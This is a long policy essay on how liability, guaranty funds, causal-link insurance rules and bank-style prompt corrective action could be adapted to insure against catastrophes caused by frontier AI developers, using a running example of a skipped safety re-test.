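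Bohn and Hall acknowledge that this does not prove that guaranty funds caused the behaviour. Rapid growth can ruin an insurer even without a guarantee, for instance if the insurer underestimates its claims. But the kind of business that grew is some evidence that the funds contributed. Failed insurers greatly expanded liability cover for individuals, while their growth in corporate liability cover was smaller and not statistically significant. Corporate claims are more likely to exceed the funds' limits, so corporate customers have more reason to check whether an insurer is sound.

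More recent research suggests that guarantees usually make little difference to how customers respond to an insurer's risk. *Market discipline and government guarantees* (Deng, Leverty and colleagues, 2025) compared business that state guarantees covered with business that they did not. It found an exception when an insurer lost an A− rating from the agency A.M. Best, a key threshold in the market. Growth in unprotected business then fell relative to protected business, by as much as 14.9 percent for commercial insurers. These results weaken the idea that guaranty funds destroy a strong source of discipline. They are still consistent with the finding about investments, because insurers can take more risk even if few customers notice.

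For AI, how much a guarantee weakens market discipline would depend on who receives the money. Bystanders don't choose which developer's model injures them, so guaranteeing their compensation removes no useful pressure on developers. A scheme could pay individuals in full but cover only part of the losses of large business customers, such as banks, that can choose between models. Those customers would then have a reason to ask about a missed re-test before signing a contract.

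### Friedman's proposal for frontier developers

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes extending the guaranty fund idea to AI. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would have to pay the rest. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, expects this to make developers watch one another.

Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. The formula might combine its computing power, model size and AI revenue, much as the American deposit insurer combines several measures to set banks' charges. Friedman argues that this would give developers a reason to become safer, because safer developers would owe less.

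However, the measures he mentions are a poor guide to safety and would mostly reward developers for being small. A developer that skips a re-test has the same computing power and revenue as one that runs it, so its share would stay the same. To reward care, the formula would have to include something like inspection results.

By default, rivals would pay nothing until the responsible developer could pay no more. Friedman calls this threshold probably the cleanest way to limit moral hazard, because the developer's owners lose everything first. But he would consider having rivals pay earlier if the developer was close to an important safety breakthrough, or if its collapse might put its staff and technology in the hands of a less careful company or a foreign competitor. Rivals could then start paying, for example, once damages passed a fixed sum or when a public authority decided that they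 should.

Keeping the developer in business would weaken its incentives, so Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer must repay over time. In the running example, if the developer put its full $25 billion value as an operating company towards repaying the $30 billion public layer, its rivals would lose $5 billion instead of $20 billion. The rivals would also become major creditors of a competitor and might be tempted to set repayment terms that held it back, so an independent administrator would have to control the loans.

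Friedman answers the broader worry about moral hazard by arguing that it already exists, because judgment-proof developers leave unpaid damages to their victims. His proposal would move that cost to other developers, which may be able to reduce the risk. If they suspected that the scheme had made a rival more reckless, they would have even more reason to intervene. They might agree on common safety practices, pay for outside audits or share tools for controlling AI models. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law to make such agreements possible.

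He also recognises that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law. If courts seldom hold developers liable, their rivals face little risk of having to pay. Friedman notes in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter account of the plan, that lawmakers would also have to define which companies belong to the scheme. A developer just below the threshold could cause a disaster that no rival would be obliged to pay for.

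### Dividing the $20 billion

Suppose the state pays the victims at once and charges its $20 billion shortfall to four rivals of the failed developer, in shares of $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion. The developer's owners lose everything, as they would without the scheme, so it gives them no further reason to run the re-test unless their rivals press them to beforehand.

The table shows each rival's share and how the shares would change if Rival C could not pay. It also shows how much the re-test would have been worth to each rival, given that it would have cut the chance of the disaster by half a percentage point.

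| Rival | Share of shortfall ($ billion) | Value of the re-test to the rival ($ million) | Share if Rival C cannot pay ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 30 | 7.5 |
| C | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 10 | 2.5 |

As before, the developer's owners would need another $75 million to make the re-test worth running. The re-test was worth $100 million to the four rivals together, so they could have paid the $75 million and still gained $25 million. This is the most favorable case for Friedman's idea, because the scheme creates enough private interest in the re-test to get it done.

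But no rival has enough at stake to pay $75 million alone, and even A and B together would gain only $70 million. At least three rivals would have to cooperate, and each would prefer that the others paid. A mutual that collected premiums from every member could solve this problem. The rivals would also need to know that the developer planned to skip the test, which it would be unlikely to tell them. An inspector with a right to see the test records could provide that information.

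### What reactor operators did before Three Mile Island

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, doubts that charges after an accident are enough to make rivals cooperate. American reactor operators have faced shared charges of this kind since 1975, which gave them a financial interest in one another's safety, much as Friedman's plan would for AI developers. Yet Trout points out that the operators created no effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they also began to pay premiums in advance to a mutual insurer.

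After the accident, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their performance. The mutual insures only members of the institute and uses its inspections to help set premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more even before anything goes wrong. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive removed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

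The history supports Trout's objection but does not settle it. Operators had only about four years under the shared charges before the accident. Besides changing the timing of payments, the accident threatened the whole industry's reputation and raised the prospect of stricter regulation. Those pressures might have produced the institute even without advance premiums. AI developers could also respond faster than the operators did, because they have the nuclear example to copy.

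Trout wants the government to require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual in which they could vote for the board. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with its own captive insurer. Friedman also expects developers to form mutuals, but he would leave the decision to them. Trout's requirement looks more likely to work, because it is hard to get even three of four rivals to pay for one re-test.

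### When the largest developer fails, or all of them do

When a scheme's largest member fails, the smaller members have to cover the shortfall without the contribution they rely on most. Suppose the formula gives the failed developer a weight of 20 and its rivals weights of 8, 6, 4 and 2. Rival A, with a weight of 8, has to pay $8 billion of the $20 billion shortfall. If the smallest rival had caused the same shortfall, the large developer would have paid about $10.5 billion and Rival A only about $4.2 billion.

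The charge could also bring down a second company. If Rival C cannot pay its $4 billion, Rival A's bill rises to $10 billion, which might put A in difficulty too. Under the insurance model law, a fund can postpone an insurer's charge if paying it would leave the insurer with too little capital, and the insurer may not pay dividends in the meantime. The other insurers pay more at first and are repaid later. In an AI scheme, the state could advance the postponed amount so that one developer's weakness did not spread to the rest.

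Postponement does not help if every developer fails. Powell (2024) describes the equivalent problem in insurance, where guaranty funds owe the losses that remain when insurers run out of capital but can charge the surviving insurers only a limited amount. States have hundreds of insurers to charge, and some let their funds borrow or impose emergency charges. AI has only a few frontier developers, and the same flaw or attack might affect several of their models.

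A disaster caused by one developer could also ruin the others indirectly. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of uninvolved companies. If governments responded to an AI disaster by shutting down rival developers' systems, the rivals would receive their bills just as they lost their revenue. The state would then have to either press them for money they did not have or leave taxpayers to cover the $20 billion.

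Money collected in advance would survive such a collapse, provided the fund had not invested it in AI companies. But five developers that each paid $200 million a year would need 20 years to collect $20 billion, not counting investment returns.

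## Laws since 1977 that ask whether the breach caused the loss

We have assumed so far that the skipped re-test in the running example contributed to the disaster. A developer facing a $30 billion recourse claim would argue that the re-test would have missed the fault or that something else caused the disaster. Insurers and their customers have argued over this kind of question for centuries. Since 1977 several countries have adopted causal-link rules, under which a breach affects cover only if it contributed to the loss. The rules differ in what counts as contributing and in how much of the payment a breach can affect.

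### The old rule on warranties

In English insurance law, a warranty is an unconditional promise by the policyholder, for example to keep a burglar alarm working. Any breach, however trivial, used to end the cover automatically. *Insurance Law Reform in New Zealand*, by the law professor Rob Merkin, traces this rule to marine insurance during the wars of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. In *De Hahn v Hartley* (1786), a policyholder had promised that a ship would leave Liverpool with at least 50 crew. It left with 46 and took on six more soon afterwards. When an enemy later captured the ship, the insurer owed nothing, even though the full crew was aboard by then.

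Courts came to apply the rule to every kind of insurance. In 1980 the Law Commission thought it "quite wrong" that an insurer could insist on strict compliance with a warranty that was immaterial to the risk, according to i-law's *The Law of Insurance Warranties*. Parliament did not change the rule until 2015, and by then other countries had tried several alternatives.

### New Zealand and Australia

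Section 11 of New Zealand's *Insurance Law Reform Act 1977* applies when an insurer excludes certain circumstances because it thinks they make a loss more likely. The insurer must still pay if the policyholder proves, on the balance of probability, that those circumstances did not cause or contribute to the loss. In *New Zealand Insurance Co Ltd v Harris* (1990), a tractor's owner hired it out after promising not to. The tractor burned at night while properly parked, and the insurer refused to pay. Merkin lists the case among those in which courts awarded damages for a wrongful refusal.

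The section also protected some policyholders who had paid for narrower cover. If a flood destroyed a car that was insured only for private use but was out on business, the insurer could have to pay because the business use had nothing to do with the flood. New Zealand's Law Commission criticised this result in 1998. The Contracts of Insurance Act 2024 keeps the 1977 test but exempts policy limits on commercial use, where a loss must occur, and who may drive or fly. The new Act will be fully in force by 15 November 2027, according to *The Contracts of Insurance Act 2024* (2026), a guide on the law firm site ah.co.nz. A public AI scheme might need similar exemptions. If the state set a developer's premium on the basis that nobody would use the model in weapons, it should not have to cover a weapons accident just because the military use did not cause it.

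Under section 54 of Australia's Insurance Contracts Act 1984, an insurer may refuse to pay if a breach could reasonably be regarded as capable of contributing to a covered loss. It must still pay for any of the loss that the policyholder proves the breach did not cause. For other breaches, such as reporting a claim late, the insurer must pay but can deduct an amount that fairly reflects the harm to its interests.

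The Australian case closest to a skipped re-test is *Maxwell v Highway Hauliers* (2014). A haulage company's policy required its drivers to pass a particular assessment. Two of its trucks crashed while driven by people who had not taken it. By the time the case reached the High Court of Australia, nobody argued that the missing assessments had contributed to the crashes, and the insurers had to pay.

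### Germany and the United Kingdom

Before 2008, a German policyholder who broke a condition usually received either the full payment or nothing. Under section 28 of the 2008 Insurance Contract Act, an insurer can refuse to pay if it proves that the breach was intentional. If the breach was grossly negligent, the insurer can reduce the payment in proportion to the fault, and the policyholder has to prove that the negligence was not gross. Ordinary negligence doesn't reduce the payment. Even after an intentional or grossly negligent breach, the insurer has to pay to the extent that the policyholder proves the breach made no difference, unless the policyholder acted fraudulently.

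The Act contains no scale of percentages, so courts have to judge how bad the conduct was. In 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a drunk driver's claim under a related section on losses caused by gross negligence. It held that in exceptional cases an insurer could reduce the payment to zero.

British insurers objected to a test of causation, so Parliament chose different words. Under section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, the policyholder has to show that the breach "could not have increased the risk of the loss which actually occurred". The government's explanatory notes give the example of a house with the wrong kind of window lock. The insurer has to pay if a flood damages the house, because no lock could have affected the flood. But the notes add that the insurer may still be able to refuse to pay even if the breach did not directly cause the loss. The section does not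 apply to terms that define the risk as a whole, and most businesses can agree to give up its protection.

An early decision on the section went against policyholders. In *MOK Petro Energy v Argo* (2024), a policy required certain pipelines to be inspected and the inspection to be certified. The policyholder arranged the inspection but not the certificate. The English High Court treated the two requirements as a single promise, so the missing certificate gave the insurer a defence even though it could not have caused any loss. Merkin thinks the decision was wrong.

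### Cause, risk and the size of the reduction

A breach can raise the risk of a type of loss without causing a particular loss of that type. Song (2023), in *Causation or correlation*, compares the claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that one woman's smoking caused her cancer. Both are causal claims, but only the second requires evidence about her case. Song argues that section 11 should require a general causal connection, as in the first claim, and that New Zealand and Australia require a connection to the individual loss.

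Two things can be statistically linked without one causing the other. Some motor insurers use a device in the car to measure how sharply a driver takes corners. Drivers who corner sharply may have more accidents on average, but this is little help to a court deciding what caused a crash on a straight road. Similarly, developers that file paperwork late might have more accidents because they are poorly managed, even if no late document caused one. That link would justify charging such a developer a higher premium, but not a $30 billion claim.

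Australian law can base the size of the reduction on the harm to the insurer, and German law can base it on the policyholder's fault. It could also depend on the probability that the breach made a difference, but English courts have generally rejected this approach in injury cases. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a hospital failed for five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury. The trial judge found a 25 percent chance that prompt treatment would have prevented his disability, and awarded him a quarter of the damages for it. The House of Lords awarded nothing for the disability because the boy would probably have suffered it anyway.

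### Three breaches by an AI developer

Suppose an auditor finds no problem with a model, but the developer sends the report to the state two weeks late. The delay did not contribute to a later disaster, so the developer would keep its cover in New Zealand. It probably should in Britain too, but a condition to "complete and file" an audit could produce the same result as the missing pipeline certificate. Separate conditions for the audit and the filing would avoid this. The answer would change if the report had described the fault that caused the disaster and the state would have stopped the release after reading it.

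A skipped re-test is harder to judge, because the disaster might have happened anyway. If the model leaked customers' data and the re-test covered only the model's ability to help make weapons, the breach was irrelevant under any of these laws. If the re-test covered data leaks but might have missed this one, the result depends on the law. In Britain, the developer would have to show that skipping the test could not have increased the risk of the leak, which it could hardly do.

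When criminals steal a model and use it to attack hospitals, their crime is the most direct cause of the harm, but the developer's poor security may have contributed. Song cites an example from the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré of someone who carelessly leaves a friend's door unlocked, giving a thief the opportunity to enter. A developer that ignored a condition to protect its staff accounts would be in a similar position if the criminals got in through one of those accounts. If an employee with permission to use the model had copied it instead, the weak protection might have made no difference. Investigators would also have to show that the attackers used the stolen copy rather than another model.

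### Evidence and the burden of proof

A New Zealand fire shows how hard it can be to separate causes. The Leggs burned garden waste from their small rural property together with waste from their landscaping business. The heap reignited weeks later in a strong wind, and the fire damaged neighboring land. AMI, which insured the rural property, had excluded liability connected with other businesses. Nobody could tell which waste had produced the embers.

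The New Zealand High Court made AMI pay because AMI could not show that the fire in the heap would have stayed out without the business waste, as Hesketh Henry's *New Zealand Fire Service Commission v Legg* explains. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2017. According to Wotton Kearney (2017), it held that AMI did not have to identify which waste the embers came from, because both kinds had contributed, and when a covered cause and an excluded cause depend on each other, the exclusion prevails. The courts differed over what AMI had to prove, but both decided the case on the wording of the exclusion, not on section 11.

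An AI disaster could easily involve a similar mixture of causes, such as an untested change by the developer and a careless setting chosen by a hospital. It would also raise the question of whether the skipped re-test would have found the fault. Investigators could try to answer this by running the re-test afterwards on the released version. If it found the fault in 60 of 100 attempts, they could estimate a 60 percent chance that it would have found the fault before release. The testers should not know about the fault beforehand, because people who know what went wrong will look harder in the right place. Using the estimate as the chance that the re-test would have prevented the disaster also assumes that the developer would have fixed the fault once it was found.

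To do this, investigators would need exact copies of the released model and of the test as it stood at the time. They would also need logs of users' requests and the model's answers and actions, along with the settings and software used with it. If the model was stolen, they would need records of who had access to it and when. Messages about the release could help show whether managers would have acted on a bad result. Customers would hold some of these records, so a duty on the developer alone would not be enough.

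Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before they settle major claims, and that governments make companies disclose severe incidents. The reports would be useful evidence in the dispute between the state and the developer, but victims should not have to wait for them.

When the evidence is poor, whoever has the burden of proof is likely to lose. The table shows what the developer would owe the state, in billions of dollars, under different rules. In the table, a breach counts as contributing to the disaster only if the re-test would have prevented it.

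| Evidence about the re-test | State must prove that the breach contributed | Developer must prove that it did not | Developer must prove that it could not have raised the risk | Debt proportional to the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent chance of catching the fault | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| 40 percent chance of catching the fault | 0 | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| No usable records | 0 | 30 | 30 | No basis for a figure |

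When the evidence is good, it makes no difference whether the state or the developer has to prove causation, because a court can see which answer is more likely. Without records, whichever side has the burden of proof would lose $30 billion. If the state had to prove causation, a developer could gain by keeping poor logs or deleting them. New Zealand, Australia, Germany and Britain all make the policyholder disprove the link between the breach and the loss once the insurer has established a relevant breach. This rule makes even more sense for an AI developer, which controls most of the evidence. If recourse is proportional to the probability that the breach caused the loss, a statute could set that probability at 100 percent when the developer has failed to keep the required records.

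### Recourse of $18 billion instead of $30 billion

If the re-test had a 60 percent chance of catching the fault, proportional recourse reduces the state's claim from $30 billion to $18 billion. Whether the state then recovers less depends on how much the developer can pay. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

| State's claim | What the state does with the developer | State recovers | Net cost to the state | Owners keep |
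|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Breaks it up | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 18 | Breaks it up | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | Keeps it operating | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| 18 | Keeps it operating | 18 | 12 | 7 |

If the state can recover only $10 billion, it gets the same amount from a claim of $18 billion as from one of $30 billion. The reduction would lower what the state recovers only if the chance of catching the fault were below a third, which would bring the claim under $10 billion. But if the developer is worth $25 billion as an operating company, the reduction to $18 billion leaves its owners with $7 billion that the state would otherwise recover. The owners might then be able to keep the developer out of bankruptcy by borrowing the $18 billion or selling shares to raise it.

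The reduction also affects whether the owners would have run the re-test, which again costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point. If the re-test catches 60 percent of the faults that would cause a disaster, the chance without it is about 0.83 percent. Under an all-or-nothing rule, if a disaster followed a skipped re-test, a court would find that the re-test would probably have prevented it, and the owners would lose their $25 billion company. Avoiding that risk is worth about $208 million to them, slightly more than the re-test costs.

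This is higher than the earlier $125 million because that figure included only disasters the test would have prevented. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the owners also pay for disasters the test would have missed. With proportional recourse, the test is worth $150 million to them (0.83 percent of $18 billion), which is $50 million less than it costs.

All-or-nothing recourse fails badly for a weaker test, though it looks better in this case. If a test would catch only 40 percent of the faults, the developer could usually prove that skipping it made no difference, and would owe nothing. Developers could then skip any test that missed more than half of the relevant faults, even though several such tests together might catch most of them. If the weaker test also cut the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, proportional recourse would still make it worth $150 million, because a developer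 that skipped it would face a 1.25 percent chance of a $12 billion claim.

The main drawback is that the parties would have to argue about a percentage. Each percentage point would be worth $300 million, so both sides would spend heavily on experts. The state could narrow the argument by measuring how reliably the tests find faults before any disaster, for instance by planting known faults in copies of a model and recording how often each test found them. This would be less useful for a kind of fault that nobody had thought to plant.

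### Breaches that happen to do no harm

Under a causal-link rule, a developer can avoid paying for its breaches through luck. A developer might skip ten re-tests without causing an accident, or skip them and cause a disaster through an unrelated fault, and in either case it would owe nothing for the breaches. Recourse could hardly ever enforce some conditions. If a developer refused to let inspectors into its offices, for example, it might be impossible to know what they would have found. American oil spill law has the same weakness, because a regulatory violation removes the polluter's liability limit only if it caused the spill.

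The old warranty rule addressed this problem by putting the whole policy at risk after any breach, but the penalty for the same breach depended on luck. A developer that filed a document late would lose nothing if no accident followed and $30 billion of cover if one did. A fine for the breach itself would be the same in either case. With proportional recourse in the running example, the fine would have to make up the missing $50 million, which means a little over $100 million if inspectors caught half of all skipped tests. The reply to the objection therefore works only if the state inspects and is willing to impose fines of that size.

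### Whose money the test should affect

These laws mostly concern what an insurer owes its own policyholder. When victims take over a bankrupt company's insurance claim, they can also take on its burden of proof. Merkin explains that the New Zealand Act of 2024 lets insurers use the same defences against victims that they had against the policyholder. A patient injured by a model might then have to prove that a re-test in the developer's laboratory would have made no difference, without having seen any of the laboratory's records.

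Even with perfect evidence, the causation test would give victims the wrong result. They would be paid if the skipped re-test was irrelevant and refused payment if it had contributed to their injuries, though they are blameless either way. A proportional rule would withhold $18 billion from them because of the developer's breach. Causation should therefore affect only what the developer owes the state. Britain's rule for neglected software updates in self-driving cars already works this way. The insurer pays injured third parties before any dispute with the owner.

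If the public layer reinsures a private insurer, the statute should also apply the same causal test to both contracts. New Zealand left reinsurance out of its 2024 Act, which Merkin calls a serious error. An insurer there may have to pay a claim because the breach had nothing to do with the loss, while its reinsurer can still refuse to reimburse it because of that breach. In an AI disaster, the same mismatch could leave a private insurer owing $30 billion without reimbursement because its client filed a document two weeks late.

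## Prompt corrective action since 1991: sanctions that rise before exclusion

A fine for a skipped re-test deters a developer only if the developer expects officials to impose it. American bank regulators lost much of their credibility in the 1980s by letting failing lenders stay open. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a series of sanctions that regulators must apply as a bank's capital falls, starting with a repair plan and ending with closure. A similar series would let an AI reinsurance scheme respond to a breach long before it had to exclude the developer.

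### Why Congress fixed the steps in advance

Savings and loan associations took deposits and lent the money to home buyers, mostly through fixed-rate mortgages that lasted decades. When interest rates soared around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and many became insolvent. Regulators often let them stay open in the hope that they would recover. This made moral hazard worse, because owners with nothing left to lose could gamble with insured deposits at the insurance fund's expense.

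Politicians also pressed regulators to hold back. In 1987 five US senators met officials examining Lincoln Savings and Loan, whose owner, Charles Keating, had raised large sums for the senators' campaigns. Lincoln stayed open until 1989, and its failure cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

The banking and savings and loan crisis of the 1980s cost the deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress and is now called the Government Accountability Office. Benston and Kaufman (1997), in *FDICIA After Five Years*, wrote that American banking at the end of 1990 was in its worst shape since 1933. In 1991, Congress passed a law requiring regulators to resolve banks' problems at the lowest long-term cost to the insurance fund and limiting their freedom to wait.

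### The five categories

Capital absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or the insurance fund lose anything. Regulators use several ratios of capital to assets. Three of them count a safe asset, such as a government bond, for less than a risky loan, and differ in which kinds of capital they include. The leverage ratio counts all assets equally. The table gives the main thresholds for national banks, in percent, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Capital measures and capital categories*.

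| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 or more | 8 or more | 6.5 or more | 5 or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 or more | 6 or more | 4.5 or more | 4 or more |
| Undercapitalised | below 8 | below 6 | below 4.5 | below 4 |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6 | below 4 | below 3 | below 3 |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | tangible equity of 2 or less |

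To qualify for either of the top two categories, a bank must meet every figure in that category's row. A bank that misses any minimum in the second row is undercapitalised. The lowest category is based on tangible equity, roughly the owners' money without assets such as goodwill, as a share of total assets.

The U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* bars a bank from paying a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. It generally gives an undercapitalised bank 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and it requires any company that controls the bank to guarantee the plan. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not grow, and it normally may not buy other companies or enter new lines of business.

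If the bank is significantly undercapitalised, or fails to produce or carry out an acceptable plan, the regulator must take at least one stronger measure, such as forcing the bank to sell shares, merge, shrink or dismiss its managers. Senior executives cannot receive bonuses without the regulator's approval.

Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, the regulator has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, in which an official takes control. The regulator can choose another course only if it documents its reasons and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator renews it. The regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so, unless the bank is solvent and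 improving and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify it as viable.

American insurers face a similar series of rising sanctions under state laws based on a model from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Regulators compare an insurer's capital with a benchmark calculated from the risks it carries. An insurer below 200 percent of the benchmark must submit a plan. The regulator examines an insurer and orders corrections below 150 percent, may take control below 100 percent, and generally must take control below 70 percent. A property and liability insurer with between 200 and 300 percent must also submit a plan if its claims and expenses exceed 120 percent of its premiums. This test can identify a company that still has plenty of capital but is losing money quickly.

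### Thirty years of evidence

At first, few banks were subject to the sanctions. In September 1992 the FDIC predicted that the rules would affect 325 institutions with $230 billion in assets, but a year later fewer than 1 percent of banks were in any of the three undercapitalised categories, according to American Banker's *Upturn Made Plans for Early Intervention Irrelevant*. Banks may have built up capital to avoid the sanctions, but judging by the headline, the economy had also recovered. Five years after the law passed, the FDIC's research director called the next downturn "the great unknown", as American Banker reported.

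Some economists doubted that the rules would have helped much in the 1980s. Gilbert, commenting on an FDIC study of that decade, noted that supervisors had usually restricted troubled banks before the new rules would have required it. Closing critically undercapitalised banks earlier would have saved little of the total cost. *The Use of Capital Ratios to Trigger Intervention in Problem Banks* (1996), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examined whether the capital thresholds would give supervisors enough warning.

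The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first severe test of prompt corrective action. More than 300 institutions failed, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). *Fixing prompt corrective action* reports that the average loss rate at failed banks was higher than before the rules existed. The severity of the crisis could explain some of that increase. But *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), a joint review by the inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, found that although regulators had applied the rules appropriately, the design of the rules was also a problem because they depended on capital.

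Reported capital falls only when a bank recognises its losses. A bank that reports $100 billion of assets and $6 billion of capital has a leverage ratio of 6 percent, comfortably in the top category. If its loans are worth $8 billion less than its books show, it is already insolvent, but its reported ratio stays at 6 percent and no automatic sanction applies until it writes the loans down.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without reaching the first step. Its parent company's common equity ratio was 12 percent at the end of 2022, nearly twice what a bank needs to count as well capitalised, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). The bank had invested deposits in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and it could leave most of those losses out of its regulatory capital until it sold the bonds. Signature Bank, which failed two days later, had a ratio of 10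 percent. Together the two failures cost the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion.

Examiners had 17 open concerns about Silicon Valley Bank at the end of 2019, and in 2021 they found "foundational shortcomings" in how it prepared for a shortage of cash. They still rated the bank satisfactory until June 2022. That summer they began an enforcement action but had not finished it when the bank failed, as GAO reported in 2023. So the automatic sanctions depended on a capital measure that fell too late, and the officials who had earlier warnings were slow to use their discretion.

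GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers based on unsafe practices as well as capital. The regulators set up a working group but decided not to ask Congress for the change. FDIC officials told GAO that the factors behind past crises might not matter in future ones. The 1991 law also required standards for bank management, but in 1994 Congress gave regulators more freedom in enforcing them. The FDIC used those standards to escalate a concern only three times between January 2018 and GAO's 2024 report.

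### Changes in 2025 and 2026

As of February 2026, Congress had still not acted on GAO's call for triggers other than capital. In August, the Federal Reserve was still reviewing when its examiners should escalate a concern, according to GAO. Regulators have also loosened two parts of the system.

In November 2025 the US banking agencies changed an extra leverage standard for banks owned by the largest banking groups. Such a bank used to need a ratio of 6 percent to count as well capitalised. It now needs between 3 and 4 percent to avoid limits on dividends and some bonuses, and falling short no longer affects its capital category, according to *Modifications to the Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Standards* (2025) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The agencies argued that the old standard discouraged banks from low-risk business. The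 Federal Reserve's board approved the change by five votes to two. Lisa Cook, a governor who dissented, warned that capital could move from the banks to their parent companies, according to Banking Dive.

The second change took effect on 2 November 2026. An "unsafe or unsound practice" is one of the grounds for ending a bank's deposit insurance. The OCC and FDIC now define it as an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. Critics said that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026) that this did not match their experience, and cited Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to focus on financial risks. The case also supports the critics, because examiners had found the bank's exposure partly through its poor stress tests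 and contingency plans.

A "likely to cause harm" standard would work poorly for AI. In the running example, no inspector could call the disaster likely, with or without the re-test, yet the re-test is worth more to society than it costs.

### A ladder for AI developers

The ladder below is a construction that adapts the bank rules to AI. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Step | Trigger | Who bears the cost | Are victims protected? |
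|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A test result, incident report or set of logs is late | Developer, in staff time | Yes |
| Repair plan | The breach continues for 14 days, or a test finds a serious fault | Developer | Yes |
| Higher premium | The developer has no acceptable plan after 45 days, or misses a deadline in it | Developer, and customers if prices rise | Yes |
| Larger retained loss | The breach continues for 90 days | Developer after an accident, or the state if the developer cannot pay | Yes, if the state pays first and then collects |
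| Limits on new releases | The breach continues for 120 days, or a second serious one occurs | Developer, and customers who have to wait | Yes, and they face fewer new risks |
| Suspension of cover for new models | The developer ignores the limits | Developer, and victims if nobody else pays them | Only for older models, unless another fund covers the new ones |
| Exclusion with run-off cover | The breach continues for 180 days, or the developer falsifies records | Developer, while the state keeps the risk from older models | For released models, until run-off cover ends |

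A bank usually weakens over months, but a developer can create an enormous risk in a day by releasing an untested model. Inspectors therefore need the power to skip steps. If a developer releases a new version without the required re-test, inspectors should be able to make it restore the previous version immediately. They should keep the slower steps for breaches such as late paperwork.

The higher premium has a precedent in deposit insurance. After 1991 the FDIC sorted banks into nine groups by their capital and supervisors' opinion of them, from 1A for the strongest to 3C for the weakest, and set their premiums by group. Because supervisors' opinion counted, a poorly managed bank could be charged a higher premium before its capital fell.

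In the running example, a fine had to exceed $150 million to cancel the owners' $75 million gain from skipping the re-test, because inspectors caught only half of all skipped tests. A premium surcharge can be smaller if the repair plan also forces the developer to run the test, because a developer that is caught then saves nothing. A developer that skips the test gains $75 million half the time and pays the surcharge the other half, so any surcharge above $75 million is enough. This assumes that inspectors find the missing test before an accident. It also ignores what the developer earns by releasing its model sooner, which could be far more than the test costs.

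A larger retained loss is less useful. If the state already has full recourse, the developer can already lose everything it owns, so a larger retained loss adds nothing. If recourse depends on whether the breach caused the disaster, the state could make a developer with an uncorrected breach repay the first $1 billion of a public payout, whatever the cause. But if the chance of a disaster is 1 percent, this costs the owners at most $10 million on average. Bank law has a stronger measure, the parent company's guarantee, which can reach 5 percent of the bank's assets. Some AI developers belong to much richer companies, and a similar guarantee would let the state collect from the parent as well.

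Suspending cover is the first step that could leave victims unpaid. The FDIC can suspend insurance on new deposits at a bank that has no tangible capital, but the U.S. Code still protects people who deposit money without actually knowing about the suspension. Few bystanders know whether an AI model has public cover, so the same exception would protect almost all of them. Only business customers that bought the new model after a clear warning would lose their protection. The state would pay everyone else and claim the money back from the developer.

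### Run-off cover after exclusion

Before the FDIC ends a bank's insurance, it must state its charges and offer a hearing, and the bank can challenge the result in court. After the insurance ends, deposits already in the bank stay insured, minus any withdrawals, for six months to two years. New deposits are not insured, and the bank must tell its customers so. During this period, the bank must keep paying premiums and following the rules for insured banks. Credit unions have a similar arrangement that lasts one year, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Duties after termination*.

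Depositors can use that time to move their money, but people whom an AI model might injure have no similar way to protect themselves, and a hospital that built its systems around the model may need years to replace it. Run-off cover for AI should therefore last as long as the old models remain in use, with extra time for victims to discover their injuries and claim. The state could limit its risk by setting a date by which the developer must withdraw the models. That would not work for a model that anyone can download, because copies would keep running. The state would have to cover such a model indefinitely or eventually leave its victims without cover.

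Repairs also need an exception, so that an old model keeps its cover after a fix that an inspector has approved. If a security fix made the model count as a new one without cover, the developer would have a reason to leave the fault in place.

An excluded developer may lose customers and soon be unable to pay premiums, so the state should collect the run-off premium in advance. If the developer fails anyway, its victims still need cover, much as insured depositors do when a bank closes.

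### Safety compliance is not one number

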